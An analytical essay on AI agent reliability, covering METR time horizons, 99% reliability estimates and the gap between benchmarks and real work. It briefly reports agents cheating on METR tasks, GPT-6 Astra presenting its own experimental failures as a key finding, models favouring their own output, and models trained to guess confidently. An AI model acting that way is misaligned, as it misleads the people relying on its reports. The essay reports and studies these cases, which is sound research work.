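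Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* goes further, arguing that "flaky" is the wrong word for agents. In its tests of routine business tasks, a second attempt often produced the same wrong answer, and models from rival companies failed the same task in the same way. The best model reliably completed 52% of the tasks. Toloka sells data for training AI, so it has an interest in finding problems that more training data might fix. But if many failures do repeat, that is partly good news, because staff can take over those cases.

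### How much weight the figures can bear

The Princeton index gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, which is a judgment call. It is easy to misread as a success rate. GPT-5.5's reliability score on GAIA is 0.79, but it answered only 63% of the questions correctly. A business that wants to know whether an agent will pay for itself can't use the index in place of a failure rate.

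The samples are also small. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Each benchmark was run with a single scaffold, and another might have given different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

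Five runs per task are enough to expose an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, but an agent that succeeds 99% of the time will usually complete all five without a mistake. Neither study can therefore distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.9% on a particular kind of request, the range that matters for much unsupervised use.

The safety scores in the Princeton study may overstate the agents' safety, because a language model read the agents' logs and decided whether they had broken a rule. Ye and colleagues tested a judge of this kind against fixed rules that checked the agents' recorded actions. Across 14 models, the judge missed 37 of the 96 violations that the rules caught. In a smaller test, giving the judge the full service records didn't help.

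A more basic objection is that reliability may not need separate attention, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but say that current models are far from it. Even below 100%, however, high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. By the study's formula, an agent that averages 99% accuracy scores at least 0.96 for outcome consistency, however its errors are spread, while one that averages 80% could score anything from 0.36 to 1. If accuracy on a bounded job gets high enough, most of the inconsistency must also disappear. But for high-stakes work without supervision, Rabanser and colleagues want reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that.

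They also admit that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the draft's trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't think it will, because, like Karpathy, they expect each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) to be about as hard as the last.

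Neither study includes the models of autumn 2026, which are considerably more capable, so the scores are out of date. Reliability has lagged behind accuracy through several generations of models, but GLM 5.2's results suggest that most of a new model's improvement can be in tasks it gets right every time.

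## How does reliability fall with task length, and how fast is it rising?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and the best-known measure of AI progress is based on that pattern. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. For the best models, the horizon grew from about an hour in early 2025 to about a working week in November 2026.

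A business that wants to stop checking refunds needs to know how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 99% or 99.9%. METR doesn't publish time horizons at those levels. Extending METR's curves gives estimates, but for a single model they range from under a minute to about ten minutes, depending on which shape of curve is used.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that marks every attempt as pass or fail.

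METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

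Next, the AI model attempts each task about six times inside a scaffold. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

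Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each AI model. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. A smaller β flattens the curve and spreads the horizons further apart. At β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1/10 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/2,100 of it.

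The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and somebody who knows the project might need much less.

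METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a shop's 3,000 daily refund requests are 3,000 tasks of about five minutes each, so the shop should care about the success rate on short tasks, which is high. Most everyday chores also fall in this range.

A model that succeeds 50% of the time across a set of tasks can still be consistent on many of them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

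### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates a faster recent pace, with horizons doubling about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

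Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites reporting by The Information, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling at that rate is a tenfold increase each year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks than the old one and that growth is still exponential, although the models do worse on work that calls for judgment.

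Progress has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made that month that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks of the forecast, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

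The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A year later, according to METR, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon grew about twelvefold between these two models, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for the leading models of November 2026 is between the ratios for these two models, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly four to ten hours.

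This could mean that reliable performance is falling further behind performance at its best, but two models are weak evidence for that. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. And Opus 4.6 was so close to the limit of the suite that a few odd results could change its curve a lot. Over the longer period from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

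Because of that match, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result badly. For example, if one task in a hundred has a broken scorer, an agent that never makes a mistake will still score 99%.

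### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Without measurements at 99%, the estimate depends on why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In May 2025, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a very simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent faces the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, and a constant one gives the same kind of decay as a radioactive isotope:

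*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the same calculation as before, but it multiplies the chance of success for each minute instead of each step.

Ord's curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and it fitted the early data about as well. It also explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had grown together, since halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon. Under this curve, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord estimated that at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, models would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

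The essay already noted that people were an exception, because their success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at twelve hours (eight half-lives) would be below 1%, but it was above 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at fixing their earlier mistakes. Another is that the figures pool people of different ability, and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

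In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

*p* = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Setting *k* to 1 gives Ord's original curve. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

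Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he concedes that the hazard rate probably isn't constant. Agents do better than the half-life rule predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The worse performance on shorter tasks is bad news for everyday software, which mostly does short tasks.

The value of *k* also changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but the rate declined in much the same way as the task went on. Progress so far has therefore stretched the curve to the right without making it steeper, and a flat curve reaches 99% only on very short tasks.

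However, agents may not become less likely to fail as they work. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, the hard ones cause most of the early failures, and the average hazard among the remaining runs falls. Ord raised this possibility in the original essay, and Nguyen and Fithian have evidence that fits it. When an AI model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent draws from METR's curve. So differences between tasks probably explain a good deal of the variation. The shop would be better off if this explanation is right, because staff can take over the kinds of request that the agent keeps getting wrong.

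### A worked example: from half the time to 99%

Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient case because METR has published detailed results for it. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 99% horizon would be

719 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 719/69 ≈ 10 minutes.

For METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon of about 70 minutes gives the slope. The 50% horizon is 10.3 times as long, so 4^(1/β) = 10.3 and β is about 0.6. The 99% horizon is then

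719 × (1/99)^(1/β) ≈ 719/2,260 ≈ 0.3 minutes, or 19 seconds.

These ratios imply a delay between a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length and a later model that succeeds 99% of the time. A factor of 69 is 6.1 doublings, and a factor of 2,260 is 11.1. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is a little under two years with a constant hazard and a little over three years with METR's curve.

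The table adds two more curves for Opus 4.6. One is a Weibull curve with the typical *k* of 0.6. The other is a logistic curve with the slope METR used for every AI model. This logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures on a five-minute task | Lag from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 51 min | 10 min | 0.5% | 1.8 years |
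| Logistic, same slope for all models | 1 h 36 min | 2 min | 2% | 2.4 years |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds | 3.5% | 3.1 years |
| METR's logistic | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds | 5% | 3.3 years |

All the 99% figures and lags are calculated, not measured. They assume that each curve keeps its shape out to 99%, where METR has little useful data; that the slope stays the same as models improve; and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

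The constant-hazard figures look too optimistic because that curve is already off at 80%, where it gives a horizon more than three times as long as METR's. The logistic curve with a shared slope is the most credible, because it best predicted held-out results when METR compared various curves. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared-slope curve beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures. It could still be wrong at 99%, even though it predicts results well overall.

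Neither curve consistently gives the longer 99% horizon. In February 2026, Ord reported that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. In the table, the Weibull figure is longer because METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is unusually flat. If the Weibull curve also had to match METR's 80% horizon, its 99% horizon would drop to about seven seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve on theoretical grounds, although METR's fits a little better, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

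The differences matter a great deal on a five-minute task, about the length of a refund request. The estimates for Opus 4.6 run from one failure in 200 to one in 20. The shop's limit was 2.5% when a mistake costs $200, so two of the curves would tell it to go ahead and two would tell it not to. (METR's tasks are mostly programming, so none of these rates is a forecast for refunds.)

Models have improved since then. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and the slopes haven't changed, the 99% horizon is between one and 35 minutes, and the failure rate on a five-minute task is between 0.14% and 2.5%. That would be good enough, or nearly so, for the shop with $200 mistakes, but the job where a failure costs $5,000 needs a failure rate below 0.1%.

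The curves also imply how quickly errors on short tasks become rarer. Each time the horizon doubles, the failure rate on a short task halves if the hazard is constant, but falls by only about a third under the Weibull curve or METR's. If the current pace holds, a tenfold cut in errors, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, would take about a year with a constant hazard and about 20 months under the other two curves. Each further nine would take just as long. This resembles Karpathy's march of nines, except that each step would take months rather than years.

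### Few tasks and uncertain human times

The suite has few long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long people take to do them. In the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. This made estimates for the best models very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May 2026, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

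A handful of tasks can also change a result by hours. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

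Human completion times are noisy even where METR measured them. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. In a set of noisy figures, the largest are likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40% and would probably raise its 80% horizon somewhat, so the gap between the two may be smaller than it appears.

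Other corrections lengthen the horizons. METR ignores the attempts in which people failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for them and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

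Errors in the human times should affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. The pace changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which nobody outside METR can check. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

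So the claim that horizons are growing exponentially is on much firmer ground than any single horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute it either.

### Odd failures on very short tasks

The slope of METR's curve matters more than the 50% horizon for estimating reliability, and it is easier to distort. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. If a model succeeds on only 90% of tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%, fitting those failures flattens the whole curve.

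To test how much this matters, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the assumed results were better than the real ones. With no failures on short tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

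Discounting those failures is reasonable when estimating how long a project an AI model can take on. But unless they come from faulty tasks, they are the most important results in the data for anyone who wants to leave software unattended.

There may be a limit to how reliable agents can get, even on the shortest tasks. One of METR's alternative curves caps the success rate at 99.5%, which roughly matches how often people fail at trivial tasks. It predicted held-back results about as well as the standard curve did. If the cap were real, a model could reach 99% on longer and longer tasks but would never reach 99.9% on any task. At the cap, 200 runs of very easy tasks would produce about one failure, so a suite with a few dozen such tasks can't confirm the cap or rule it out. METR chose the 99.5% figure rather than estimating it from the data.

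### Tasks between two and thirty minutes

All these curves depend on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and comparing that difficulty with human time. The two rose together over most of the range, but difficulty was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was, on average, barely harder for the models than one that takes three.

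An increase in the 50% horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The horizons that change most under their improved curve belong to models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, whose 50% horizons lie far beyond the flat stretch, it makes little difference.

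The flat stretch does matter for their 99% horizons, because several of the estimates above fall inside or near it. If difficulty hardly changes there, a model that reaches 99% on two-minute tasks should need only a little more improvement to reach it on most tasks of up to half an hour. The lag for such tasks could then be shorter than estimated from the curves, and models might become dependable at a wide range of office chores at about the same time. It would also be harder to predict which chores, because for tasks of this length, the time a human takes is a poor guide to whether the model will fail.

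The same method raises a doubt about the newest figures. The old suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the working-week horizon depends on tasks that METR added later. In October, Nguyen and Fithian pointed out that the relation between human time and difficulty might not stay linear beyond the old limit. If longer tasks are no harder in the range of several days, as is the case between two and 30 minutes, horizons could grow quickly there while reliability on five-minute tasks barely improved.

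## Do test results hold up in real work?

Agents usually do worse in real work than on tests, partly because whoever builds a test has already done some of the work. The builder picks a task with a clear end, writes full instructions, gathers the files and decides what counts as success. METR's time-horizon tasks, for example, are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program, and METR calls them "cleaner" than the work people are paid for.

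*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of METR's methods, quotes METR's list of what its tasks leave out. Automatic marking excludes most tasks that call for a value judgement. The agent never has to deal with other agents, rarely has to manage limited resources and rarely fails because of a single mistake. Its environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. METR turned these and other differences into 16 "messiness" factors, and in early 2025 no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure is long out of date, but METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, since code can pass every automatic test and still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

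Tests don't always overstate how well AI systems do in real work, though. The research group Epoch AI describes a benchmark called APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote tasks from their own fields. The agent has to search through many irrelevant files, and the makers used language models to make the tasks harder. Such tasks could be more difficult than typical office work, so measuring the gap between test results and real performance requires records of real work.

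### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI, which estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome.

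OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A task that needed help doesn't count as a success here, even if it was eventually completed. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Many of the tasks that agents didn't finish alone in October therefore probably needed a correction or two rather than a fresh start.

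The averages also combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). The 79% may be less impressive than it looks, because if most training runs are healthy, an agent that always reported no problem would also score well.

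Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the figures, because success is harder to judge in open-ended work, where agents tend to do worse. The classifier can also be wrong, as the AI judge tested in *Claw-Eval* often was. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not changed. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

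Google's figures support the same conclusion. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Agents therefore handled about one change in eight alone. That share depends on how engineers work as well as on what agents can do, because some engineers who stepped in might have got an acceptable result by waiting.

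### Is the real horizon thirty times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses these company figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam compares 80% time horizons. The benchmark horizons are METR-style estimates based on each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

For matching models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The ratios are above 100 for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Naam also estimates that the best model of 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

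A rough calculation gives a figure close to twelve minutes, even though the agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If I use 2.8 and 5.7 hours to represent the two bands in OpenAI's October data and fit METR's logistic curve to their success rates, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. The March rates give 51 minutes and 13 minutes, so the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly changed. I wouldn't put much weight on the 80% result, because I fitted each curve to only two points and extended it far below the shortest band. Still, it fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

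One of the three objections Naam takes up is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons. The conversion could well be off, but other estimates are also far above OpenAI's 12 minutes. METR's trend suggests an 80% horizon of roughly four to ten hours for the leading models of November, which is 20 to 50 times as long. Even the 70 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, is nearly six times OpenAI's figure.

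The 33-fold gap compares OpenAI's models with themselves, so it would remain unexplained even if Anthropic were far ahead of both companies. Such a lead would only mean that OpenAI and Google are poor guides to the best agents at work. Anthropic would need to be about five doublings ahead, or a year and a half at the recent pace, to have an internal horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

The public evidence is too limited to measure Anthropic's lead. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. But "leading" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) might have been more conclusive, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR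 found most informative.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in another team's system, but a person has completed most of METR's tasks. A few impossible requests lower a 50% horizon only a little but an 80% horizon a lot, because if 20% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete all the others to reach 80% overall. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks in its October data were impossible, but if it was a fifth, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16.

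People also hand over harder work as models improve, which holds measured success down. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human corrects for length but not for other sources of difficulty. For example, a researcher who used to spell out every step of a three-hour job may now write two sentences and expect the agent to work out the rest. This could explain part of the slow growth in the internal horizon. However, if researchers have also learned which tasks to keep for themselves, that would raise measured success, and OpenAI's data don't separate the two effects.

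The two horizons may also be based on how long different kinds of people take. METR times people who are new to a task. Witkin points out that when METR tried issues from its own codebase, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times METR normally uses. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a job that counts as six hours for METR might count as 20 to 70 minutes for OpenAI. That difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold.

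Different ways of measuring task time, together with impossible tasks, could account for nearly all of the gap, so Naam hasn't shown that METR's chart is wrong. But the warning still holds for a manager deciding what to delegate. Managers judge a task by how long an experienced employee would take, and some of their requests will be vague or impossible. OpenAI's figures are a better guide for them than a benchmark horizon of several hours.

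### Freelance projects that clients paid for

If agents improved only on tests that a program can mark, they should have made little progress on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the index, which gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

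In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that about eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

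The number of acceptable results on 240 projects rose from about 6 to about 99 in 13 months. Some of that gain came from the software around the models, since the Center for AI Safety also improved this scaffold for its later tests. But the figures are still good evidence that progress extends to work that can't be marked automatically.

A client who accepted Fable 5.2's work without checking it would still get something worse than a professional's in nearly six projects out of ten. The index's projects also come with a finished brief, so they don't test whether an AI can find out what the client wants, which a freelancer usually has to do first.

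### Work at Epoch and METR

Epoch AI has run a smaller but more demanding trial using its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades their output by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean they completed 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output had an employee submitted it.

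One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why such work is risky to leave unchecked. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it limited their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1's mistake was easier to spot. Although it had many examples of Epoch's house style, it produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

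*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own research may not catch many problems.

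The trial covers a handful of tasks at one organisation, and its average understates progress in one respect. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered can keep a test's scores low even as more work is automated.

METR has seen a similar split between kinds of work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still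 thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The philosophical task is more informative, because many capable people would also fail to design a test that METR's specialists would want to use.

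### What carries over to real work

Test results seem to carry over to real work best when a person or program can quickly tell whether the work is right. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. This is much easier when a computer can check an answer in seconds than when it takes months to learn whether a research direction was good. Quick checks also help after training, because an agent that can run its code and see it fail can try to fix it before anyone else is affected.

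OpenAI's figures don't fit this explanation well. Developers can test code for running models, yet agents succeeded at only a quarter of those tasks on their own. This may be because the code has to work with large internal systems that agents have little information about, and because some faults appear only under heavy use. A quick check is useful only if it covers what the user cares about. For a refund, software can instantly compare the amount with the order, but it can't as easily tell whether the agent correctly identified which of three items the customer was complaining about.

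Most everyday chores are much easier than the work in these trials. A clerk needs about five minutes to process a refund, while OpenAI's headline figures are for tasks of two hours or more, and a freelance project may need skills that most adults don't have. So neither 46% nor 41.3% is a sensible estimate of how often an agent would process a refund correctly. But an easy chore can have much of the messiness that METR's tasks leave out. An agent that books a restaurant by phone has to deal with another person, and someone else may take the last table while it compares two places. If it gets the date wrong, the family may not notice until they arrive on the wrong evening.

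## Why do capable models fail at easy tasks, and does more training cure it?

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy asked how Claude Opus 4.7 could restructure a 100,000-line program yet tell him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he would need to bring the car. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, his explanation is that models do very well on the kinds of task their developers chose to train them on and struggle with other tasks, even ones a person would find easy.

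This explains why the failures occur in such odd places, but not how they happen. Researchers have found several specific causes, and training has reduced some much more than others.

### One unlucky choice

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. That choice then becomes part of the model's input. Suppose a customer who ordered three items tells an AI agent that "the second one" arrived broken. The model might give an 80% chance to the second item on the order and 20% to the second parcel. If the software picks the parcel, the agent will probably look up the wrong item, refund the wrong price and send the customer a reply about the wrong item.

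Always picking the most likely option makes repeated runs more alike, but it doesn't improve the model's interpretation of the letter. The agent would get this letter right every time, but it could still consistently fail on a slightly different one. The Princeton study found that some variation remains even with the randomness switched off.

Many errors are systematic rather than random. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) had two small models answer each problem 24 times without seeing their other attempts. On a set of maths problems, 46% to 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On two sets of programming problems, the figure ranged from 41% to 78%, though this may count different bugs as repeats if they produced the same error message.

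Ordinary training does reduce failures due to chance, because it makes the model more likely to pick the right option. For example, the chance of misreading a letter might fall from 3% to 0.1%. However, a better model also starts to solve harder tasks some of the time, as the newer Claude and GPT models did in *Claw-Eval*, so inconsistency tends to move to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

### Rewards for guessing

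Language models sometimes confidently state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to both pretraining and post-training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to some errors even if the text contains none. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect tell true statements from false ones. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The proof uses a test in which the model must sort valid statements from random errors, with half of each. The model's rate of false output is roughly at least twice its error rate on that test. This implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at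 least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

The second stage, post-training, should teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare Model A, which says when it is unsure, with Model B, which is otherwise the same but always guesses. Suppose both models can answer 70 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the rest has a one-in-five chance of being right. Model A scores 70 and Model B scores 76, because six of B's 30 guesses are right. The other 24 are false statements, but developers who pick the model with the higher score will still pick B.

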